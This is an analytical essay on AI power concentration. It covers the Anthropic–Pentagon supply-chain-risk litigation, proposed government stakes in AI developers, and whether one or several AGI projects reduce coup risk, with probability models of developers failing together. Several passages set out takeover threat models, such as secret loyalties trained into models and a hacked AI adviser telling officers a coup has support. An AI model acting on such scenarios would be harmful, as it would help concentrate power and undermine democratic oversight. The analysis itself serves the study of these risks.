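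In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao that section 4713 did not require a hostile motive. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's petition quotes the majority as reading "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the product, even if it does so openly and for good reasons. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse a task during a military operation.

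The D.C. Circuit majority relied on two incidents that Lin had treated as minor. In the first, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation overseas. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection. The majority thought the episode had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

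The majority also found that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views. It excused his failure to notify the company in advance, reasoning that a response would not have changed his decision. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have held that section 4713 requires the same kind of malicious intent as section 3252, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

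Her reading would protect a supplier that openly sets limits on its product. The majority's reading could apply well beyond AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks, for example, whether a cloud company would become a supply-chain risk by warning that it will cut off service if the government doesn't pay.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It complained in its petition that it had received less procedural protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted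 that the full court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases.

Meanwhile, both rulings stand, and together they make the exclusion much narrower than the one Hegseth announced. The department can bar Claude from work done for it, but according to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' work, a contractor may still be free to use Claude in its other business. Steptoe noted that by mid-October the department had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

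### Who should set the limits

The department's strongest argument is that elected officials, who answer to voters, should decide, within the law, how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it may not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

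People who worry about concentrated power have reason to take this seriously, because a developer that can train limits into an army's AI might also be able to train in a secret loyalty. Government lawyer Eric Hamilton told a court that Anthropic might "manipulate the software" if it disliked what the military was doing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

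But that concern gives little reason to exclude Anthropic in particular. Other developers' models are black boxes too, and OpenAI's contract left it with more control over its running models than Anthropic had over Claude. The department and outside cloud providers also tested each new version of Claude before the military used it. Testing may miss a well-hidden loyalty, but excluding the company that stated its limits openly doesn't help find one in another company's model.

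Anthropic could accept the department's right to choose another supplier and still object to the punishment. When Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March, she wrote that if officials were worried about the chain of command, they "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*).

The two courts' accounts of the motive are easier to reconcile than their verdicts. The department would probably have dropped Claude over the refused contract term even if Amodei had said nothing in public. It is harder to explain by that refusal alone the government-wide ban and the attempt to make every military contractor boycott Anthropic, which Trump and Hegseth announced in posts attacking the company's ideology.

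Anthropic and the Pentagon still describe the restrictions differently. In a November interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development, far more than the two exclusions in its court filings. He also said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities".

### How a willing rival lowered the cost of exclusion

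When a supplier refuses a condition, the buyer can accept the refusal or go elsewhere. Suppose Claude's permitted uses are worth $100 million a month to the department, and the two forbidden uses would be worth another $5 million a month. Accepting Anthropic's terms for two years would cost the department $120 million in forgone uses. If a rival will supply everything, switching would cost about $80 million: $30 million in forgone uses while the department phases Claude out over six months, and perhaps $50 million for the switch itself. If no rival will, dropping Claude would cost the same $30 million plus $105 million a month for the remaining eighteen months, or about $1.9 billion.

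The figures are invented, but they explain why Hegseth could treat the refusal so lightly. If every developer had refused, compromise would have been much less damaging to the department than exclusion. But a single willing developer was enough, as in the earlier calculation about a ruler who needs only one supplier. Anthropic's refusal did cause some delay, since the department was still moving classified work to other models in September. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

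Refusing was expensive for Anthropic, but it survived. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about being associated with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. But the dispute won it sympathy, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps within a day of the ban. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the most any company had raised in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

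Anthropic could rely on private customers only as long as the government let them do business with it. Lin's temporary order of 26 March blocked Hegseth's boycott within a month. Had the boycott stood, Anthropic might have lost cloud providers and large customers that had no objection to its terms but needed to keep their military contracts. Facing a similar choice in April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, partly because the country was at war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company that sold mainly to the military, or faced a government that ignored court orders, would have been in a much weaker position.

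One refusal is also weak evidence about developers in general, because Anthropic had made safety part of its identity and its founders could resist pressure from shareholders. OpenAI's acceptance of lawful uses does not show that it would help with unlawful ones. An order to fire on protesters or arrest legislators would be much easier to recognise as wrong than a disputed contract clause, and more employees would probably refuse to carry it out. But a ruler planning a coup could threaten executives with far worse than a lost contract.

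### Several vendors as the government's own tool

The dispute also supports the earlier point that a government can use several vendors to get around a refusal. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. His January memo strengthened the department's position by requiring the same clause in every contract. Developers could still compete on price and quality, but they had little room to compete on restrictions.

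The government also has a legitimate reason to use several vendors. If Claude had been the only capable model on classified networks, Anthropic's leaders could have threatened to withhold it during a war. But having several vendors protects the public less well when officials are the ones misusing AI, because they choose the vendor that replaces one that refuses.

Congress could address that weakness by writing limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. The department would then have to apply them to every vendor, so no developer could win a contract by accepting what another had refused. Such a law would also be consistent with the department's condition, which covers only lawful uses.

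## State ownership and a single national project

The Pentagon, as a customer, tried to change Anthropic's terms. A government can also buy shares in a developer, take the company over, or replace all the developers in its country with one national project. Officials would gain different powers in each case, but only the national project would remove every domestic rival.

### From customer to sole developer

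| Government's role | What it can decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Large customer | The terms on which it will buy | The Pentagon's AI contracts |
| Minority shareholder | Little, unless its shares carry enough votes or a board seat | Intel |
| Holder of a special share | Whether the company may take certain listed decisions | US Steel |
| Full owner | Who runs the company | Tennessee Valley Authority |
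| Sole developer | Who may build the technology at all, and who may use it | The Manhattan Project |

A special or "golden" share can give its holder a lot of control even if it is worth almost nothing. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the American government received a share that lets the president block plant closures and the relocation of the headquarters, among other things. That September US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had warned the company's chief executive that Trump would use the share. China has done something similar with ByteDance, which now develops AI. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

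A veto formally lets officials block a decision but not order one, though in practice they can trade their consent for something else. For example, a government with a veto over a developer's new data centres could approve them only if the developer retrained a model the way officials wanted.

A government that fully owns a company does not need to bargain with the people in charge, because it can replace them. The US president nominates the directors of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, and the Senate confirms them. In 2025 Trump dismissed so many of them that the board could not make major decisions. But a government that owned OpenAI outright would still face competition from Anthropic and Google. Centralisation, in which only one project in a country or alliance trains frontier models, would end that competition.

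### The American talks about shares in AI companies

The idea that the US government should own part of the AI industry came largely from OpenAI. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI as Trump explores AI* (Thubron, 2026) cites a report by the news site NOTUS that Altman raised the idea with Trump in 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. Trump told reporters in early June that companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that this put Trump on the same side as the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

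Trump's advisers disagreed about where the shares should go. According to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Either plan could spread the profits widely, but under a state fund officials would hold the shares and any voting rights. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea, and the order that shut off Fable and Mythos in June made the talks more awkward.

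In July OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5% stake in the company. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* gives a November valuation of $1.25 trillion, at which the stake would be worth about $62.5 billion. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

TIME (2026) asked Trump about OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview on 28 September. He said no to nationalising the leading developers, Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He added that he makes many such deals and does so for the country, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. The Miami Herald reported that the government has invested in nearly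 a dozen companies since he returned to office. His answer is good evidence that he is open to the idea, but it had not yet led to a plan for AI shares.

The Intel deal gave the government little formal control. In August 2025, the government received about 9.9% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, without a board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. (Thubron's figure of $11.1 billion includes earlier grants.) The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A stake on those terms would change little at Anthropic, where the founders will hold about 61% of the votes, or at OpenAI, where a foundation appoints the directors.

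More worryingly, the government evidently had a good deal of influence over Intel before it owned any of the company. About two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Tan went to the White House, Trump began to praise him, and the government got its shares.

Trump has described much cruder pressure on an AI company. Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) quotes him saying that the Justice Department told the head of "one of the big ones" to "get ready to go to jail" over something bad the person was reportedly doing with AI. Trump agreed with the interviewer that the person had then changed everything. He named nobody, and his account is the only evidence for the story, so it is better evidence of how he thinks about controlling these companies than of what happened.

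Owning shares in AI developers would mainly change the government's incentives. Suppose the government owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, and was deciding whether to delay Anthropic's next model. If the delay moved $100 billion of value from Anthropic to OpenAI, the government would gain $5 billion. With 5% of each company, it would gain nothing from the transfer, which is an argument for taking equal stakes. But it would then have a reason to protect both companies from a newcomer in which it had no shares. Thubron cites critics who argue more generally that a government shouldn't be both shareholder and regulator.

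### One Western project or several

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compared a single project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They use "Western" mostly to mean American. They envisage a single project formed by a government-backed merger of all the existing ones, or by closing all but the leader. They call the article a rough research note, and their firmest view is that nobody should be very confident that centralisation would be good.

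A single Western project would have no domestic competitor to beat, so it would have less reason to neglect safety for speed. Davidson and Hadshar think this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project might still race one another, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Merging them would also remove the reasons competitors have to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research.

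The United States would need a long enough lead over China to slow AI development at a dangerous moment without being overtaken. Pooling all American chips in one project might lengthen the lead, but China might respond by pooling its own, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. A large government project might also be bureaucratic. To take invented numbers, if pooling added four months to a six-month lead, but bureaucracy and a Chinese crash programme each removed three, the lead would shrink to four months. Davidson and Hadshar could not tell whether a single project would lengthen or shorten the lead. They add that a project sold to the public as a way to beat China might be politically hard to stop, even with a long lead.

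A single project has fewer computer systems to defend against theft, and the government would probably help defend them. But a project on that scale would attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. It might also employ more people than the companies it replaced. In an example from the discussion below the article, three laboratories with 100 employees each become one project with 1,000, any of whom could be a spy.

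A commenter there calculated that a spy agency with a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model would have a 70% chance of stealing at least one model from three projects, if splitting its effort reduced its chance against each to 33%. The authors replied that several projects need only be secure enough, not as secure as a single project would be, and that the government could probably protect two to five of them against well-resourced state attackers.

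Davidson and Hadshar are most confident in their argument that a single project would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover misconduct or a secret loyalty. No competitor would force the project to sell its best models, so everyone else might have to use much weaker AI. The project would also be closer to the government, partly because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

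They do describe one case in which a single project could spread power more evenly. If several American companies would otherwise leave China so far behind that the United States could dominate it, a slower national project might let China keep up. They put little weight on this case because it depends on many things going a certain way.

On balance, Davidson and Hadshar think centralisation is probably bad because it would concentrate power. They might change their minds if only a single project could be made secure, or if regulation failed to restrain a race between companies. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control at under 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept much more concentrated power in return for a safer development process. Davidson and Hadshar also think the difference between a good and a bad version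 of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

They reject the argument that centralisation is bound to happen anyway. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily only one. A government can get what it needs for national security through contracts. And rules could keep the leader from running away, for example by making it sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips.)

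That last rule limits how much better the leader's AI can be than what its rivals can buy, however fast progress is. Rivals could always buy a model about a year old if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or about six months old if it grows a hundredfold. A rule that set the delay in months would let the capability gap widen as research accelerated.

### More projects, more chances

The most forceful objection in the discussion is that every additional project is another chance to build something catastrophic. The commenter who raised it compared building a new AI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some deadly ones. The commenter thinks destroying or extorting people is easier than protecting them, so a safe AI from one project would not make up for a dangerous one from another. A single careful project could inspect each AI it built and stop when it saw a warning sign.

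Davidson replied that one responsible project among several might keep the others from building dangerous AI, either by finding and sharing a reliable way to make AI safe or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training methods lead AI to seek power. With only one project, the outcome would depend on that project being responsible.

Both arguments follow from the same arithmetic. Suppose each project independently has a 5% chance of building a catastrophic AI and a 40% chance of finding a reliable safety method.

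| Projects | At least one builds a catastrophic AI | At least one finds a safety method |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 3 | 14% | 78% |
| 5 | 23% | 92% |

Which column matters more depends on whether the discovery spreads in time and whether safe AI can defend people against the dangerous kind. The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. Davidson thought that one good project could do the most good at present levels of capability, but that this could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. The chances are also unlikely to be independent, since developers hire from one another and use similar methods. If they all make the same mistake, five projects are hardly more dangerous than one and hardly more likely to find the solution.

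Davidson later became more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six.

Other commenters disagreed about whether a government project would slow AI down. One who expected it to do so considered this its greatest advantage. As evidence for a slowdown, a commenter cited research on nuclear fusion, where for decades one faction won most of the public money to build ever larger versions of a single reactor design, the tokamak. Another replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics regardless of how the money was spent. The fusion case is too disputed to be strong evidence, but it does illustrate how a single funder can close off alternatives that competitors might have tried.

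### Public models, partnerships and shared votes

Some supporters of public ownership want the state to add a developer instead of replacing the existing ones. In 2023, Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, called for governments to build publicly accountable AI models as an alternative to companies' for-profit ones. In a similar effort, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre in Switzerland released Apertus, an open-weight model, in September 2025. They also published its training data and methods, which almost no company does.

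A public developer could refuse to support a private company's bid for power, and people could use its models if private companies cut them off. But Apertus, Switzerland's publicly funded model, is far from the frontier. A public project would need tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to check the leading developers. The legislature would also have to protect it from the government of the day, because it would otherwise be of little use against the officials who appoint its managers.

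Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* in 2024 that the US government would eventually lead a project to build superintelligence, probably through a joint venture with AI and cloud companies. He thought the project might look more like defence contracting than nationalisation, and that close allies would join. He argued that if AI becomes as important as nuclear weapons, an unelected chief executive should not command it, and that the American government at least has courts, elections and a chain of command that have lasted for over two centuries.

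That is a good argument against leaving one dominant company alone, but a weaker one for putting the dominant AI under one president. Courts and elections make a president more trustworthy than a chief executive, and obedient AI could help a president ignore them.

An international project would spread control among governments. Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill have suggested Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, as a model. The United States at first had 61% of its votes, but later rules capped any member at 40%. Under simple majority voting, the United States could decide alone with 61% but would need partners with 40%. If important decisions required two-thirds of the votes, a 40% share would still let it block them.

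Votes are of limited use if the data centres are all in one country, because that country's government could send soldiers to take them. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's article raised a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that deals with this better. A coalition would coordinate several projects, each training its own AI on its own machines, so every member would still have an AI project of its own if another broke the agreement.

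No government can regulate an AI race between countries the way Washington can regulate one between American companies. Adam Thierer, of the free-market think tank R Street, argued in 2023 that a global authority to control AI would be unwise and unlikely to work, because many countries would never stop developing AI while their adversaries continued. Davidson and Hadshar also thought it very unlikely that the United States and China would agree to work together, although one of them thought the case for a joint project was stronger than the case for a purely American one.

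### When a government and a developer need each other

A government can control a developer without owning it. Suppose public contracts provide most of a company's revenue, its engineers need security clearances, and it needs government approval to deploy chips abroad and release new models at home. Its directors would still be legally free to refuse an order, but refusing could ruin the company.

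A government can also come to depend on a developer. If one developer's AI analyses the government's intelligence, writes its software and plans its operations, officials cannot drop that developer without losing much of their ability to govern, and they may need its help even to investigate it. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would start to retire its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to carry astronauts, though he backed down within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed the contracts of SpaceX, which now owns a frontier developer, and found most of them too important to cancel.

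When a government and an AI company depend on each other, each has a reason to help the other stay in power. A president could steer contracts, chips and approvals to the favoured company, and its executives could give him AI that obeys him personally. Market shares and capability scores would not reveal the danger, because rivals might have equally good models and satisfied customers throughout. But those rivals would be shut out of the networks where the decisive AI runs, and the government could delay their models if they objected.

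Such an alliance might not last, because presidents change favourites. Seven months after banning Anthropic's products from the government, Trump spent more than two hours at dinner with Amodei and told TIME the next day that he liked Amodei a lot. If presidential favour changes this easily, a developer that is out of favour has some reason to wait, and every developer has a reason to stay on good terms with the president.

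Having several developers gives some protection against an alliance between the government and one of them, because the companies left out have the money, lawyers and motive to complain. In a single national project, the government and the developer would be allied from the start, with no excluded companies to complain.

### What could replace rivals inside one project

Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that convinced them a single project would respect the checks on it once it had enormous power. They object that such checks are a matter of policy, whereas a company that ignores its competitors may go out of business. Some of the functions that rivals serve are easier to replace than others.

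| What rivals provide | Substitute inside one project | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another supplier for customers | Many companies adapt and sell the project's models | The project can withhold its newest model from all of them |
| Outsiders able to find a secret loyalty | Independent auditors with full access and equally good AI | The project supplies their AI and may control their access |
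| Other jobs for staff who refuse | Legal protection, and a right to report to Congress | A dissenter has no other frontier employer to join |
| A company that can say no | Several institutions must approve dangerous uses | Someone may later abolish the rule |
| Opponents with comparable AI | Courts, legislators and allies hold their own copies | The copies go out of date |

One design would limit the project to the large first stage of training, safety tests and the further training needed for those tasks. More than five private companies would then refine and sell the models. The project could not lobby, advertise or charge the public monopoly prices, and no other American developer would race it to train larger models. Customers would be much better off than under an ordinary monopoly.

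The design still lets the project build AI researchers for its own use. If automated research is what produces a runaway lead, the project would keep the most dangerous capability inside the organisation with the fewest competitors. Enforcing the ban on outside activities would also require inspectors who could detect secret use of the internal models. The rules for a training-only project could be strict, but they would have to cover what its AI does internally as well as what it sells.

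The American nuclear programme is a useful precedent because Congress turned it into a government monopoly in 1946 and tried to build checks into it. A civilian commission owned the bombs, and a special committee of Congress oversaw the commission. In 1952 the government added a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, to compete with Los Alamos, and the two have long reviewed each other's designs.

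Competition between the laboratories made it easier to catch technical mistakes, but it gave nobody a way to resist the president, since both worked for the same government. Presidents also gradually ended the separation between the civilians who owned the bombs and the soldiers who would use them. They began transferring the weapons to the military in 1951, and by the late 1960s the military held practically all of them. Officials had sensible reasons for the transfers, such as the need to respond quickly to an attack, and a future government could give the same reason for removing a veto over AI.

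Copies of the model held outside the project would be harder to take back. Suppose Congress, the courts and several allied governments each ran the project's latest model on machines they controlled. If the project then stopped sending updates, they would at first have comparable AI. If capability grew tenfold a year, the project's AI would be about three times as capable as theirs after six months, and if it grew a hundredfold, ten times as capable. The copies would give Congress and the courts some months to act, but unlike a rival developer, their holders could not train a better model.

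## How many developers, and how independent

Rejecting a single national project does not settle how many developers would be enough. Counting companies is a poor way to decide, because some are too small to stop anyone and a single order, shortage or mistake can disable several at once.

### Five companies that count as 2.4

Suppose five developers have 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5% of the compute used to train frontier models. Their Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 4,150, the same as for about 2.4 developers with equal shares (10,000 divided by 4,150). Economists call this number the effective number of firms, an idea Akimitsu traces to M. A. Adelman in 1969.

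The smallest companies barely affect the effective number of developers. If the two with 5% shares merged, the actual number would fall from five to four, but the effective number would fall only from 2.41 to 2.38.

The effective number can also hide how weak the leader's rivals are. One developer with 64% of the compute and thirty-six with 1% each would also give an effective number of about 2.4, but the leader would have 64 times as much compute as any rival. The rivals' combined compute is therefore a useful second measure. In the five-company example, the rivals together have 40%, or two-thirds as much as the leader. If all five companies were equal, any developer that made a bid for power would face rivals with a combined four times its compute.

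American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index exceeds 1,800, the level for about 5.6 equal firms. Until 2023 the threshold was 2,500, which corresponds to four equal firms. The agencies chose these thresholds to protect customers, so they are weak guidance on how many developers it takes to prevent a coup.

Which AI systems people use can matter more than who has the compute. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army can choose among several AI advisers, but most of its officers use the best one. A few plotters can therefore reach most of the officers by hacking a single adviser, and they have it tell everyone at once that a coup already has broad support in the military.

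### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers who design safety equipment face a similar problem. A power station may have several emergency generators in case one fails, but a single event can disable them together, as the 2011 tsunami did to nearly all the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Engineers account for such events with the beta-factor model, which divides each machine's chance of failure into a part from causes that affect only that machine and a part from causes it shares with the others.

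For AI developers, let p be the chance that a developer fails to act as a check when somebody makes a bid for power. Let b be the fraction of p that comes from a shared cause, such as a government order that stops every developer. The shared cause then occurs with probability bp. Each developer fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − b)p, and all n do so with probability ((1 − b)p)^n. The chance that all of them fail is therefore about

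bp + ((1 − b)p)^n

This is slightly too high because it double-counts the rare case in which both things happen. The table uses p = 0.3 to match the earlier examples in which each rival had a 0.7 chance of stopping a bid.

| Developers in a position to act | No shared cause, b = 0 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 12% | 17% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 6% | 15% |
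| 10 | under 0.001% | 6% | 15% |

Nobody has measured p or b for AI developers, so the percentages are only illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on them. Adding developers shrinks the second term of the formula towards zero but leaves the first term, bp, unchanged. With b at 0.2, going from five developers to ten barely reduces the chance that all of them fail. Three developers with b at 0.1 would all fail about 5% of the time, slightly less often than ten developers with b at 0.2.

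Adding developers keeps helping for longer if each one is unlikely to act. Suppose p, the chance that a developer fails to act, is 0.8, which may be more realistic if most executives would rather stay out of a fight. With b at 0.2, all five developers would fail about 27% of the time, and all ten about 17%.

The model is too simple in at least two ways. It treats a shared cause as affecting either every developer or none, but a cloud provider's decision might disable only two. It also comes from a field where failures are mostly accidental, such as a flood disabling generators, whereas someone planning to seize power would look for vulnerabilities that the developers share. The right value of b may therefore be higher during a takeover than everyday experience would suggest.

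### Do separately trained models fail together?

One possible shared cause of failure is a flaw in the models themselves. In the earlier example of a robot that needed three developers' systems to approve its orders, at least one system would refuse an illegal order 97% of the time. If a fifth of each system's failures came from a flaw they all shared, that rate would fall to about 93%.

There is some evidence that models from different companies make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

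More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In the smaller set, coming from the same company raised the agreement between two models' errors by about two percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in just one model's accuracy raised it by more than five. This weakens the hope that several frontier developers will provide several independent judgements, because frontier models are the more accurate ones.

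Some of this agreement may be harmless. Many questions have one particularly tempting wrong answer. And if the official answer is mistaken, good models will agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with results that resemble the table above. Up to 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% received none. Some of these rejections are legitimate, since some applicants are a poor fit whoever reads their CV, but adding firms did not give every applicant an independent second chance.

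A second piece of evidence comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events that had since been decided. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The paper suggests the models learned from much of the same internet text, had similar training on human feedback, and use the same basic design.

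These correlations are weaker evidence of dependence between models than they seem. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had never met, because each outcome would produce the same error for both. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a broader version of this objection. Whether models seem to agree too much depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. Changing those choices can change the conclusion drastically.

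None of these tests measures obedience, so two models that make the same mistakes about history could still follow different people's orders. The results are more relevant to auditing, where one company's AI looks for faults in another's. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. An AI auditor might miss a weakness it shares with the model it is examining.

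If contractors all design weapons with one developer's AI, they create a similar weakness. Forethought warns that an AI working under time pressure might reuse the same software across many weapons, so an attacker could compromise most of them through a few flaws.

### When three is stable and four is not

Developers could also form alliances against one another. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) studied a related problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies*, a theoretical paper on how the inner circle of a dictatorship changes. In their model, any group with more than half of the circle's total power can expel everyone else, and those expelled lose everything. The survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each prefers fewer and weaker partners. No member can make a binding promise not to turn on an ally later.

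Suppose the members have almost equal power, but not exactly equal.

- With two members, the slightly stronger one has more than half the power and expels the other.
- With three, any two could expel the third. But the weaker of those two would then be alone with the stronger, who would expel it next. It refuses to join the plot, so all three stay.
- With four, any three have about three-quarters of the power. They know that a group of three is stable, so they can safely expel the fourth. They prefer to expel the strongest, since that leaves more for each of them.
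- With five, any three have about 60% of the power, which is enough to expel the other two.

A group of six also shrinks to three. A group of seven is stable because three members have only about 43% of the power, so they cannot act alone. They would need help from at least one other member, who would refuse because the three would expel it afterwards. The same reasoning gives stable groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and, in general, 2^k − 1 members. Adding one member to a stable group can therefore make it unstable.

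These numbers depend on the rule for expelling members. If expelling someone took more than two-thirds of the power, the same reasoning would make groups of two, four and seven stable, and a group of three would shrink to two. Large differences in power also matter. If power were proportional to compute, the developer with 60% of the compute in the earlier example could expel the other four by itself under the original rule.

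The paper's setting differs too much from AI development to conclude that the world needs exactly three or seven AI developers. A majority of AI companies can't vote another out of existence. They would have to sabotage it, cut off its supply of chips or persuade a government to close it, and it might still have its staff and models afterwards. Developers also don't know one another's strength, since the best models may be secret, and their relative strength can change within months. The paper also leaves out everyone beyond the inner circle. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of this field, treats mass protests and revolutions as threats to a regime alongside palace coups. Similarly, an AI developer has to worry about courts, customers, soldiers and its own government as well as its rivals.

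The assumption about promises fits much better. Contracts bind companies today, but no court could enforce a deal to share power after a successful takeover. If two companies plot together, the weaker has good reason to expect that it will be next, whereas each of three plotters may feel protected by the other two. An alliance of three against a fourth is therefore more plausible than an alliance of two against a third.

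### What today's developers have in common

Two developers can be independent in one respect and tied in another. The table compares the main developers on ownership, leadership, chips and cloud services, government, and model lineage (the earlier models that a new one was built from or learned from).

| Developer | Notable outside owners | Who has control | Chips and cloud | Government | Model lineage |
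|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | Directors appointed by a foundation | Mostly Nvidia chips, largely rented | United States | Its own |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google | Seven founders, with a trust | Google, Amazon and Nvidia chips, largely rented | United States | Its own |
| Google | Public shareholders | Page and Brin | Its own chips and data centres | United States | Its own |
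| Meta | Public shareholders | Zuckerberg | Mostly Nvidia chips | United States | Its own |
| SpaceXAI | Public shareholders | Musk | Mostly Nvidia chips | United States | Its own |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Alibaba has invested in Moonshot | Separate managers, whom the state can direct | Nvidia and Chinese chips, some of them abroad | China | Their own, allegedly with help from Claude |
| Mistral | ASML, Nvidia | Its founders and other investors | Mostly Nvidia chips | France and the EU | Its own |

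The American developers look most independent in leadership. No person runs two of them, and some of their leaders dislike each other and have fought in court. They look least independent in who governs them, since one administration has authority over all five. They also all depend on TSMC, although its failure would hurt them slowly.

The number of developers that could resist a bid for power also depends on who makes it. If Google's leaders made the bid, Anthropic would be at a disadvantage because it runs partly on Google's chips, while OpenAI has fewer known ties to Google. If Anthropic's leaders made it, Google and Amazon could help stop them by withdrawing much of Anthropic's computing power. A president could try to silence all five American companies, leaving only foreign ones to resist. If China's leaders made the bid, the American companies could resist but the Chinese ones probably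 could not.

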